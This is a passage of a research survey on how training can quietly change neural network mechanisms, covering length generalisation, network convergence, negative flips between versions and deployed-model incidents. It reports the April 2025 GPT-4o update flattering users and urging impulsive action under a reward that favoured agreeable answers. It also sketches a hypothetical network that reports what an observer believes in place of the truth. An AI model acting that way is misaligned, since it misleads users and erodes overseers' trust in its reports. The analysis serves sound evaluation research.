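Longer training can also make length generalisation steadily worse. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 400 million parameters for 80,000 steps on texts of about 2,000 tokens, and tested them on finding and using information in texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. With weight decay, performance on these longer texts peaked at about 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, it peaked at 44,000 steps, with a score 55 per cent higher, but fell by almost half by the end of training. These curves show the best of three runs in each setting, so the exact timing is uncertain.

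Weight decay therefore had the opposite effect from in modular addition, where it helped networks to generalise. Zhou and colleagues had found that stronger weight decay slightly improved the chance of success on long sums, so its effect on extrapolation evidently depends on the task.

Dropout, which sets randomly chosen parts of the internal state to zero during training, greatly reduced the decline. This appears to conflict with the finding by Zhou and colleagues that a dropout rate of 0.2 severely harmed addition. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute the difference to where the network applies dropout. Transformers usually apply it just before normalisation, a step that rescales the internal state to a standard size. Dropout raises the average squared size of the state, so normalisation shrinks it more during training than in use. The average input to the next layer is multiplied by approximately

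(1 + κ·p/(1 − p))^(−1/2),

where p is the dropout rate and κ is the mean square of the part that dropout affects, divided by that of the whole state. With p = 0.2 and κ = 0.5, the average is about 6 per cent smaller in training than in use. Applying dropout after normalisation avoids this mismatch.

The researchers also tested SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model, using a checkpoint trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. They restricted attention in some layers to nearby text and trained the model on a further billion tokens, without making the texts longer. In a simple test of finding one fact in a text, the model scored 100 per cent at the training length both before and after this further training. At twice that length, it scored 0 before the further training, 100 per cent after it with well-placed dropout, and 0 after it without dropout.

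The simple test at the familiar length would therefore not have shown the complete change at twice the length, but a broader set of tests at that length would have revealed a side effect, because the average fell from 83.4 to 74.1 per cent. Milder dropout made this decline smaller but extended the model's range less.

### Gradual overfitting as a rival explanation

Vasylenko and colleagues describe the decline as overfitting to length, in which a network becomes increasingly specialised to the lengths in its training data. They do not claim that one mechanism replaced another. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) had earlier explained, in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, how overfitting to length could happen in recurrent networks, which summarise all their input so far in an internal state.

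In one version of Mamba-2, a widely used recurrent language model, the standard deviation of the state's values almost doubled between 2,048 tokens, the training length, and 8,192 tokens. Such states don't occur in training, so training doesn't correct any bad responses to them. A smaller Mamba-2 model handled long texts well early in training and failed on them only after training on about 13 billion tokens or more, at least 7.5 times the amount a common rule recommends for its size.

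A network's accuracy on long inputs can fall from 100 per cent to 0 without a mechanism swap. Suppose a network stores a number and multiplies it by a factor a at each step of the input. Ideally a would be 1, and the answer counts as right if the stored number stays within 10 per cent of its original value. With a = 1.0005, the network is right for inputs of up to 190 steps, but with a = 1.002 it is right only up to 47. If training inputs have at most 40 steps, both versions have perfect training accuracy. But if a drifts from 1.0005 to 1.002, accuracy at length 100 falls from 100 per cent to 0, even though the network still uses the same feature in the same way.

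Buitrago Ruiz and Gu repaired the problem with another 500 training steps, about 0.1 per cent of the original training, in which the model began each text in the state it had reached at the end of a different text. Models trained on 2,000-token texts could then handle 128,000 tokens. This quick repair fits the idea that the underlying computation was sound and needed only a small correction. It does not rule out a swap, because a small change in the strengths of two existing mechanisms can also reverse a network's answers.

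Gradual drift and a mechanism swap should look different at intermediate checkpoints. Under drift, the length at which errors begin should shift smoothly, and the errors should look like failures of the original method. After a swap, the answers should match a different rule, perhaps at many lengths at once. Scores averaged over long inputs don't show which pattern occurred.

Longer training can improve extrapolation as well as harm it. Cai and colleagues took checkpoints of a 360-million-parameter language model from between steps 160,000 and 2.56 million of pretraining and fine-tuned them on addition and mazes. The later checkpoints handled longer problems better. They had more pretraining to build on when they learned the new tasks, whereas Vasylenko and colleagues measured how a model's existing skills extended to longer texts.

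### New combinations of known parts

Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, tested composition with tables that map each three-bit string to another. If table g turns 000 into 010 and table c turns 010 into 101, applying g and then c turns 000 into 101. They trained 50,000 recurrent networks first on eight tables, then on those tables together with all 64 ordered pairs, leaving out two of the eight inputs for each pair.

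A network can learn pairs of tables by applying one table after the other or by memorising the answers. The first method needs only the 64 entries in the eight tables, while the second needs another 384 answers for the training examples. Nevertheless, only about 2 per cent of the networks got more than 80 per cent of the unseen cases right, and 0.75 per cent got more than 90 per cent, though most had mastered the training cases.

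The architecture could compose the tables. When the researchers trained a network's internal state directly to follow the right steps, the network answered 96 per cent of all cases correctly without training on any pairs. Ordinary training could therefore have found a compositional solution, but it rarely did. Success depended on details such as the order of the tasks and weight updates, and the initial weights did not determine the outcome. The researchers compared networks only at the end of training, so the result shows that runs differed, but not whether any network had switched from memorising to composing.

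Csordás and colleagues suggest that composition is hard for standard transformers partly because each layer has its own weights and may learn an operation only if training required it in that layer. The same limitation kept the transformers of Wang, Yue and colleagues from combining reserved facts. Layers that share weights can reuse an operation at any point in the network.

More recent work shows that a network can lose an ability to produce new combinations as training continues. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes diffusion models trained on strings from an artificial grammar. Diffusion models learn to generate data by removing noise. With 16,384 training strings, the models first learned to produce new grammatical strings and later began to copy training strings. With 256, they produced grammatical strings only once they were memorising. The time before memorisation began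 grew in proportion to the number of training strings.

This is the reverse of grokking, and resembles how some transformers moved towards ridge regression before memorising their training tasks. But the new strings came from the same grammar as the training sample, so checking whether the models produced new strings or copies would reveal the change without an off-distribution test.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its familiar score

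Developers often use early stopping, which ends training when performance stops improving on held-out examples similar to the training data. Csordás and colleagues found that this can select a network that extrapolates badly. They used COGS, a dataset of English sentences that networks translate into logical formulas, which includes a separate test on new combinations of words and structures. An earlier study reported 35 per cent accuracy on this test with early stopping. Turning early stopping off in that study's code raised accuracy to 65 per cent, and further changes raised it to 81 per cent.

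The researchers then trained their own networks for 50,000 steps and marked where early stopping would have ended training. In some cases, accuracy on new combinations at that point was less than half its final value. Three versions of the network all finished with 100 per cent accuracy on familiar sentences, but their average accuracy on new combinations ranged from 62 to 80 per cent.

Loss did not reliably indicate accuracy, even when measured on the new combinations. On COGS and another dataset, both loss and accuracy on these inputs rose during training. This can happen when a network gets more answers right but becomes more confident in the ones it gets wrong. The checkpoint with the lowest loss would then have lower accuracy than later ones.

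Early stopping ended training too soon on COGS. In the experiments of Vasylenko and colleagues, training for as long as the loss on familiar lengths kept falling would go past the point of best extrapolation. Generally preferring early or late checkpoints therefore cannot solve the problem. Csordás and colleagues recommend that datasets include separate validation examples for the kind of generalisation that matters, with a harder set held back for the final test.

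## Evidence that separately trained networks converge on the same mechanisms

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can extrapolate very differently, yet they often develop similar features and circuits. This similarity supports the strongest argument against arbitrary mechanism swaps. Training can replace a mechanism only with one that also fits the data, and if almost every run ends up with the same mechanism, there may be few others to switch to. The argument should get stronger as training data become more varied, because each new kind of example rules out some mechanisms.

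The universality hypothesis is the claim that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish a strong version, in which all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, from a weak one. In the weak version, networks draw on a common family of solutions, but which of them a particular network uses is somewhat arbitrary. Weak universality would still allow swaps, but only between members of that family.

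### Shared features in image networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier from different initial weights. The networks reached nearly equal accuracies, between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. The researchers recorded every unit's activity on the same held-out photographs, then paired each unit in one network with the most correlated unit in another. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some units had almost exact counterparts and others had none. Matches were closest in the first layer and poorest in the fourth.

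Comparing networks unit by unit can understate their similarity, because one network may use six units to represent what another represents with five. Li and colleagues found that groups of units in different networks often carried the same information even when the individual units did not match.

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues offered more evidence for universality. According to Chughtai and colleagues, Olah's team found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine detail, in the early layers of many image models, implemented by similar circuits. But networks that share these early features can still classify images by different rules. For example, a network that recognises cows by the animal itself and one that recognises them by the grass could share the same edge and texture detectors.

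### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as networks grow, their internal representations of the same things become more alike, even between image models and language models, because the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

To test for convergence, researchers give an image model a set of pictures and a language model the matching captions. One measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how all the items relate to one another in each model. Another finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many appear in both lists.

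*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that network size alone can inflate such scores. If the internal states of two networks are unrelated random noise with d dimensions each, their CKA on n items is about d/(d + n). With 1,024 items, that is 0.5 when d is 1,024 and 0.89 when d is 8,192. The expected overlap between lists of neighbours is about 1 per cent for any d. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs that could match by chance.

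Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions and repeating the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layers. They set a threshold τ at the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. A raw score s above τ becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and a lower one becomes zero. With τ = 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. Across 204 pairs of image and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

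Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure also compare different things, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations.

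For mechanism swaps, how networks process an input matters more than how they represent it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters often represent an input similarly but process it differently. Their representations converged mainly in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches a decision, and most strongly on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones (CKA of 0.864 against 0.612), so some of the similarity between trained models probably comes from their shared architecture.

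### Circuits in language models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) give the best evidence that a mechanism can persist through a long training run, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied Pythia, a family of language models that van der Wal and colleagues later extended with new seeds. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that kept at least 80 per cent of the whole model's performance when they fed the rest misleading input.

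One task requires a model to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that John has appeared before, others steer attention away from him, and a final group raises the score of the remaining name or lowers that of the repeated one. In a model with 160 million parameters, the heads performing these steps changed during training. One head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. But the same steps still accounted for most of the model's performance, with scores generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the final step.

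Here the parts changed without a mechanism swap, since the model still reached its answer in the same way. The measurements would not have detected a rival mechanism that had no effect on the answers, such as the linear subnetworks Ahuja and colleagues found in networks that mostly followed the hierarchical rule. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

Another of their tasks, which is relevant to the grammar rules, required the model to continue phrases like "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. A network that matched the verb to the most recent noun would get this wrong. Once models had learned the task, they mostly kept the ability, and only the smallest, with 70 million parameters, became markedly worse late in training. This fits the expectation that models trained on natural text are unlikely to return to the linear rule.

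Individual heads are less consistent across separate runs. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 variants of small language models, with up to 50 seeds each. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Even 0.70 may overstate the resemblance, because attention weights are never negative, so unrelated heads also have some similarity, and choosing the best match raises the score further.

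In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to be more important to the model than others in the same layer. But the running internal state that all heads read from and add to was much more stable than the heads. A form of weight decay also made heads more alike across runs, so how much networks converge depends partly on training settings that may hardly affect performance.

Researchers can also compare networks using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that express an internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Finding the same features in two networks would support universality. However, Bali and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders do not learn a canonical set of concepts, even when they reconstruct the internal state accurately, so two dictionaries may differ because of the autoencoders rather than the networks. A shared dictionary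 also would not show which features each network uses to produce its answers.

### Ten seeds for each model size

Van der Wal and colleagues had ten seeds for each of five model sizes, including the original Pythia runs. The runs developed in similar phases. From about step 1,000, parts of speech, sentence structure and other linguistic properties became easier to read from the models' internal states. This improvement had mostly levelled off by step 10,000.

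Although the models shared a course of development, they did not end up giving the same answers. Their agreement on individual answers, where 1 is perfect agreement, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The researchers suspect that the early peak arose because all the models began with the same wrong default answers.

Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in training loss and poor final performance. To find when these runs diverged from the others, the researchers described each checkpoint by statistics of its weights and used a statistical model to assign it to one of five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers skipped one and later returned to an earlier one. They departed from the normal order long before their test scores fell. The problem eventually showed in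 both the loss and the scores, so this was not a hidden swap, but it shows that a problem can be detectable in the weights before it is visible in performance.

### Rival circuits for modular addition

Modular addition is a harder test of universality because researchers can work out a small network's algorithm in detail. Networks can reach a general solution through grokking that represents numbers as angles and adds them, but researchers found that this is only one of several solutions.

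Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Some transformers used the known method, which the paper calls the clock. Others placed the two numbers on a circle but then took the midpoint between them, which the paper calls the pizza. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 10 and 6 lies towards 8, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line.

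The two methods give a possible answer c these scores, where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is zero when the numbers are directly opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their different sums. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell from 100 to 32.8 per cent.

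Architecture influenced which method a network learned. The clock method has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible, while the pizza method needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. Across separately trained networks, the method changed sharply from the pizza to the clock as attention strength increased, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Many networks used neither method in a recognisable form. Only about 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones.

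Chughtai and colleagues extended the question from addition to other operations, such as combining two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. They found that networks turn each reordering into a matrix, multiply the matrices and pick the answer that best fits the product. Adding angles is a special case of this method. Several sets of matrices can represent the reorderings, and across 50 seeds the networks differed in how many sets they used and which ones. The researchers concluded that the evidence supports weak universality and counts against strong universality.

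Later work challenged even the claim that the networks share an algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that another team examined networks trained in the same way on reorderings and concluded that they used a different method. The disagreement shows how hard it is to establish that two networks share a mechanism, even when they are tiny and researchers can inspect every weight.

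McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the trained networks, each unit responds to a loosely defined set of evenly spaced answers. When the network adds up units with different spacings, the right answer gets the highest score. After the researchers relabelled the numbers to allow for the spacing, first-layer units from clock, pizza and simpler networks all had nearly the same wave-shaped response. Networks usually stayed accurate when the researchers replaced the units' responses with fitted waves, although later layers of transformers needed a more complicated kind of wave.

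Whether this counts as convergence depends on how detailed the comparison is. Switching between the clock and pizza algorithms would not change a network's answers, because no pair of numbers is off-distribution in this task and successful networks of both kinds answer every pair correctly. Experiments on modular addition can therefore show whether networks share an algorithm, but not whether networks that look alike on familiar inputs also agree on unfamiliar ones.

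### Similarity measured on familiar inputs

Most measures of similarity between networks use inputs like those in training, where two different features can look the same. Suppose a unit in one network outputs 1 for red and −1 for blue, while a unit in another outputs 1 for circles and −1 for squares. If every input is a red circle or a blue square, the correlation between the two units is 1. If 1 per cent of the inputs break this pairing, the correlation is still 0.98. If all four combinations of shape and colour are equally common, it is 0.

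The matching method of Li and colleagues would therefore pair a colour detector with a shape detector. Shuffling the inputs, as Gröger and colleagues did, would not expose the error, because the correlation is real on those inputs. So high similarity on familiar data is weak evidence that two networks will give the same output for a red square.

### Convergence on a sequence or on a shortcut

Runs can also converge on the order in which mechanisms appear, which makes a swap easier to predict but no less likely. In the character-labelling task, runs with different seeds all moved from in-context learning to the hybrid strategy, and all the question-formation runs on the original data settled on the linear rule first. Comparing only the finished networks would miss the mechanisms they had shared earlier.

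When training runs split into two groups, as some did in grammar and long addition, there are few candidate mechanisms, but two are enough for a swap.

Networks can also converge on the wrong mechanism. The three architectures that Scimeca and colleagues tested all relied mainly on colour when other features predicted the label equally well. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI alignment, which means ensuring that a system tries to do what people want. They suggest that training may favour a simple, misaligned solution for some time even when the data favour a more complex, aligned one. If the data and architecture cause this preference, many training runs could share it.

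### Representations and dispositions

Networks that represent the world in the same way could still use those representations differently. On the Waterbirds dataset, a new last layer changed which feature determined the answer, even though the earlier layers stayed frozen. In a small example from *Agent Embeddings* (2018), networks that balanced a pole well had more similar representations than networks that balanced it badly, but the successful networks' actions diverged. One network can push left and then right while another pushes right and then left, and both keep the pole up.

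*Convergence Without Understanding* compares AI systems with mammals, many of which have similar early visual areas, although their systems for planning and decisions differ greatly between species. The analogy is only suggestive, because developers often train AI systems on similar feedback, which could make their dispositions converge too, though that would need separate evidence.

In the example of the diamond in the vault, two networks could each represent both the truth and what a person watching the camera would believe, yet differ in honesty, with one reporting the truth and the other reporting the person's belief.

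### What convergence makes easier

If networks tend to learn one of a short list of mechanisms, researchers can predict what each would output and look for inputs on which those outputs differ. Without such a list, they would have to search for unfamiliar behaviour with little idea of what it might be.

Findings from one training run can also apply to others. The heads that copy names appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in Pythia models of very different sizes, so researchers can use a small model to decide when to examine a larger one. Van der Wal and colleagues found that statistical models fitted to the weights of networks with 31, 70 or 160 million parameters could identify the two failed runs among those with 410 million. This is a modest success, since there were only ten runs and the two failures stood out clearly. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps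 to predict final performance reliably, which was too late to save much of the computation in a bad run.

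## Updates to deployed models that passed their evaluations and behaved differently

Some updated models in AI products have passed the developer's tests and then behaved in ways that surprised users, so evaluations can miss changes in behaviour. None of these cases by itself shows a mechanism swap, because the developers had changed something else, such as the training data, the reward or the model's instructions.

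### Negative flips

A new version of a model can be more accurate on average and still fail on cases that the old version got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls these cases negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of all test cases.

Suppose accuracy on 1,000 test cases rises from 90 to 92 per cent while 3 per cent of the cases flip from right to wrong.

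| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rose by only two points, but 80 cases changed between right and wrong. The two accuracy figures alone are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 80 negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. These flips may also fall mostly on one kind of case. If the old version got all 40 cases of some kind right, and all 30 negative flips are among them, accuracy on that kind drops from 100 per cent to 25. The update is then much worse for someone who uses the model only for such cases.

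Yan and colleagues found that flips occur even when only the initial weights change. Two copies of an image classifier each reached 78.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet but differed on 10.4 per cent of the test images. If half of those differences went each way, replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2 per cent of the images, which the old copy classified correctly and the new one would get wrong. Flips also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the old network on new data, so starting from the old weights does not prevent them.

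If two versions made unrelated errors, the expected negative flip rate would be the old accuracy times the new error rate, which is 0.9 × 0.08 = 7.2 per cent in the example above. The relative negative flip rate is the actual rate divided by this expected rate, here about 42 per cent. Yan and colleagues trained a smaller classifier twice and found an actual rate of 6.44 per cent and a relative rate of about 30 per cent, so the two copies shared many of their errors, but far from all.

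To reduce flips, the researchers added a penalty to the loss for departing from the old network's outputs and made it six times as heavy on training examples that the old network had classified correctly. This method, focal distillation, reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent but raised the error rate from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent. A uniform penalty reduced the flip rate only to 3.90 per cent. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks in each version worked best, with a negative flip rate of 1.70 per cent and fewer errors overall, but running 16 networks is too expensive for most products.

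Language models have the same problem. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, fine-tuned Llama 1 and its successor Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Accuracy barely changed, from 72.74 per cent with Llama 1 to 72.91 per cent with Llama 2, but 10.27 per cent of the answers were negative flips, which Llama 1 got right and Llama 2 got wrong. Counting changes in both directions, more than a fifth of all answers switched between right and wrong.

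Echterhoff and colleagues trained the new model's added weights further to reduce negative flips. When the model being trained predicted the next token correctly, training moved its output towards the new model's, and otherwise towards the old model's. Negative flips fell by about 40 per cent, to 6.10 per cent of answers, and accuracy rose to 79.53 per cent. Part of the fall in flips came from the higher accuracy, since the relative negative flip rate fell only from 52 to 41 per cent. The method helped less when the new model was already much better than the old one, and slightly increased flips in one such case. They warn that it could also transfer the old model's biases.

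Some researchers argue that consistency between versions matters even when both are wrong, because users may have learned to work around particular mistakes. An update can also lose robustness, the ability to withstand deliberately altered inputs. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea of negative flips, cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, to include losses of robustness.

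Testers can find negative flips by comparing the two versions' answers to ordinary test inputs case by case, but this comparison would not reveal a hidden mechanism swap. When the question-formation networks switched rules, they still answered familiar questions correctly, so the negative flip rate on those questions was zero.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, an early study of changes in a commercial product that attracted wide attention, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. Among other tasks, they asked the models 500 questions such as whether 17077 is a prime number, and told them to reason step by step.

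| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers about primes | 97.6 per cent | 2.4 per cent | 7.4 per cent | 86.8 per cent |
| Programs that passed without editing | 52 per cent | 10 per cent | 22 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21 per cent | 5 per cent | 2 per cent | 8 per cent |

GPT-4's average answer about primes shrank from 821 characters to about 4. The June version left out the reasoning and usually just answered "No".

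Many people concluded that GPT-4 had lost an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could score 100 per cent by always answering "prime". They tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. They left out numbers with a factor below 30 so that a model could not use shortcuts such as checking the last digit.

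The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Even when a model listed the possible divisors, it usually didn't check them. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, all four versions were equally bad at the task, and the updates had changed only the default answer.

The prime numbers were ambiguous inputs because checking for divisors and always answering "prime" give the same result on them, whereas composite numbers distinguish the two methods. A test with equal numbers of primes and composites would have revealed the guessing but could have hidden the change between versions. A model that always answers "prime" and one that always answers "composite" would both score 50 per cent, though they disagree on every question.

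The result for programs also had a simpler explanation than lost ability. The June versions put extra formatting marks around their code, and the test counted such programs as failures. When the researchers later removed the marks, GPT-4's June success rate was 70 per cent, up from about 50 per cent in March. On a set of visual puzzles, GPT-4's overall score improved slightly, but the June version failed some puzzles that the March version had solved (negative flips).

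Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which come mostly from pretraining, from its behaviour, which developers regularly change by fine-tuning. They accept that a change in behaviour can harm users as much as a lost capability, since prompts and software that relied on the old behaviour may stop working. The prime-number result is weak evidence about mechanisms, because both versions of GPT-4 were guessing and a shift in the model's bias between two words would be enough to reverse its guesses.

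### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI made such updates by fine-tuning a pretrained model on examples of ideal responses and then using reinforcement learning, with several reward signals scoring the model's own responses. The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and one added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

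OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of a user also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

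A modest change in the weighting of rewards can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30 per cent of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.85 to 0.83. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.84 to 0.80.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness looked good overall. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety evaluations focused on harm that a malicious user might cause, so they were not designed to catch a model that was too agreeable to ordinary users.

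Some of the experts who tested the model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no evaluation of sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against good evaluation results and positive reactions from users, and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

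The A/B test was probably weaker evidence than it seemed. It measured users' reactions partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in the new reward signal. If users rated agreeable answers too highly, both the training and the test would have favoured those answers.

OpenAI monitored the new version for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that it was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

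The company then committed to treating problems such as deception, hallucination and unreliable or unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. It also added sycophancy evaluations, planned an optional early trial for interested users, and promised to announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, though that decision may not have resulted from the 2025 changes.

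This case differs from a hidden mechanism swap in two ways. First, the reward had changed, and the change directly favoured more agreeable responses, whereas in the grammar experiments networks switched rules while the data and the loss function stayed the same. Second, users encountered the new behaviour in ordinary conversations within days. The tests did not detect it because they did not measure sycophancy, which explains the failure without assuming unfamiliar inputs or a model that recognised it was being tested.

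### A habit that spread beyond its reward

A more recent case from OpenAI was harmless but bears more directly on how behaviour generalises. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces why successive models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. No evaluation score fell and no training measurement spiked, so nothing pointed to a particular change as the cause.

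The investigators found a clue in the optional "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful. This personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, so there were about 78 times as many mentions per response with the personality as without it. The reward signal designed to encourage the personality also favoured creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI checked, it tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above responses to the same task without them.

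OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model used the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the personality as with it. Some of the model's responses had also gone into later fine-tuning data, which could reinforce the pattern. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, used the creature words even more than GPT-5.4.

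This is good evidence that training a model to behave a certain way under one set of instructions can change its behaviour under others. A test limited to the rewarded personality would not have shown the habit spreading. But the reward and the reuse of model-written text are enough to explain the habit, and OpenAI's account gives no evidence that one internal mechanism replaced another.

### Changes outside the weights

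Users can also see changed behaviour when the weights are the same. The developer may have changed the system prompt or the software around the model, or the servers that run it may have a fault. None of these is a mechanism swap, which by definition happens during training.

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the company traced the problem to faults in its infrastructure. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. In the worst hour, misrouting affected 16 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. Anthropic acknowledged that it had taken too long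 to notice the problems.

Complaints returned in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Fortune (2026) reports that several users cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The company's own account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, identifies three causes, none of which involved retraining:

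| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers, but users found the tool less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion on every turn, so the model became forgetful and repetitive |
| A system prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse coding |

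Anthropic chose the reasoning setting as a trade-off after internal tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Users valued the lost quality more than the company expected. The deletion bug went unnoticed in code reviews, automated tests and use by the company's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it.

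The new line in the system prompt is the clearest case of an evaluation set that was too narrow. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final responses. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and found no decline on the chosen evaluations. During the later investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop for both models tested.

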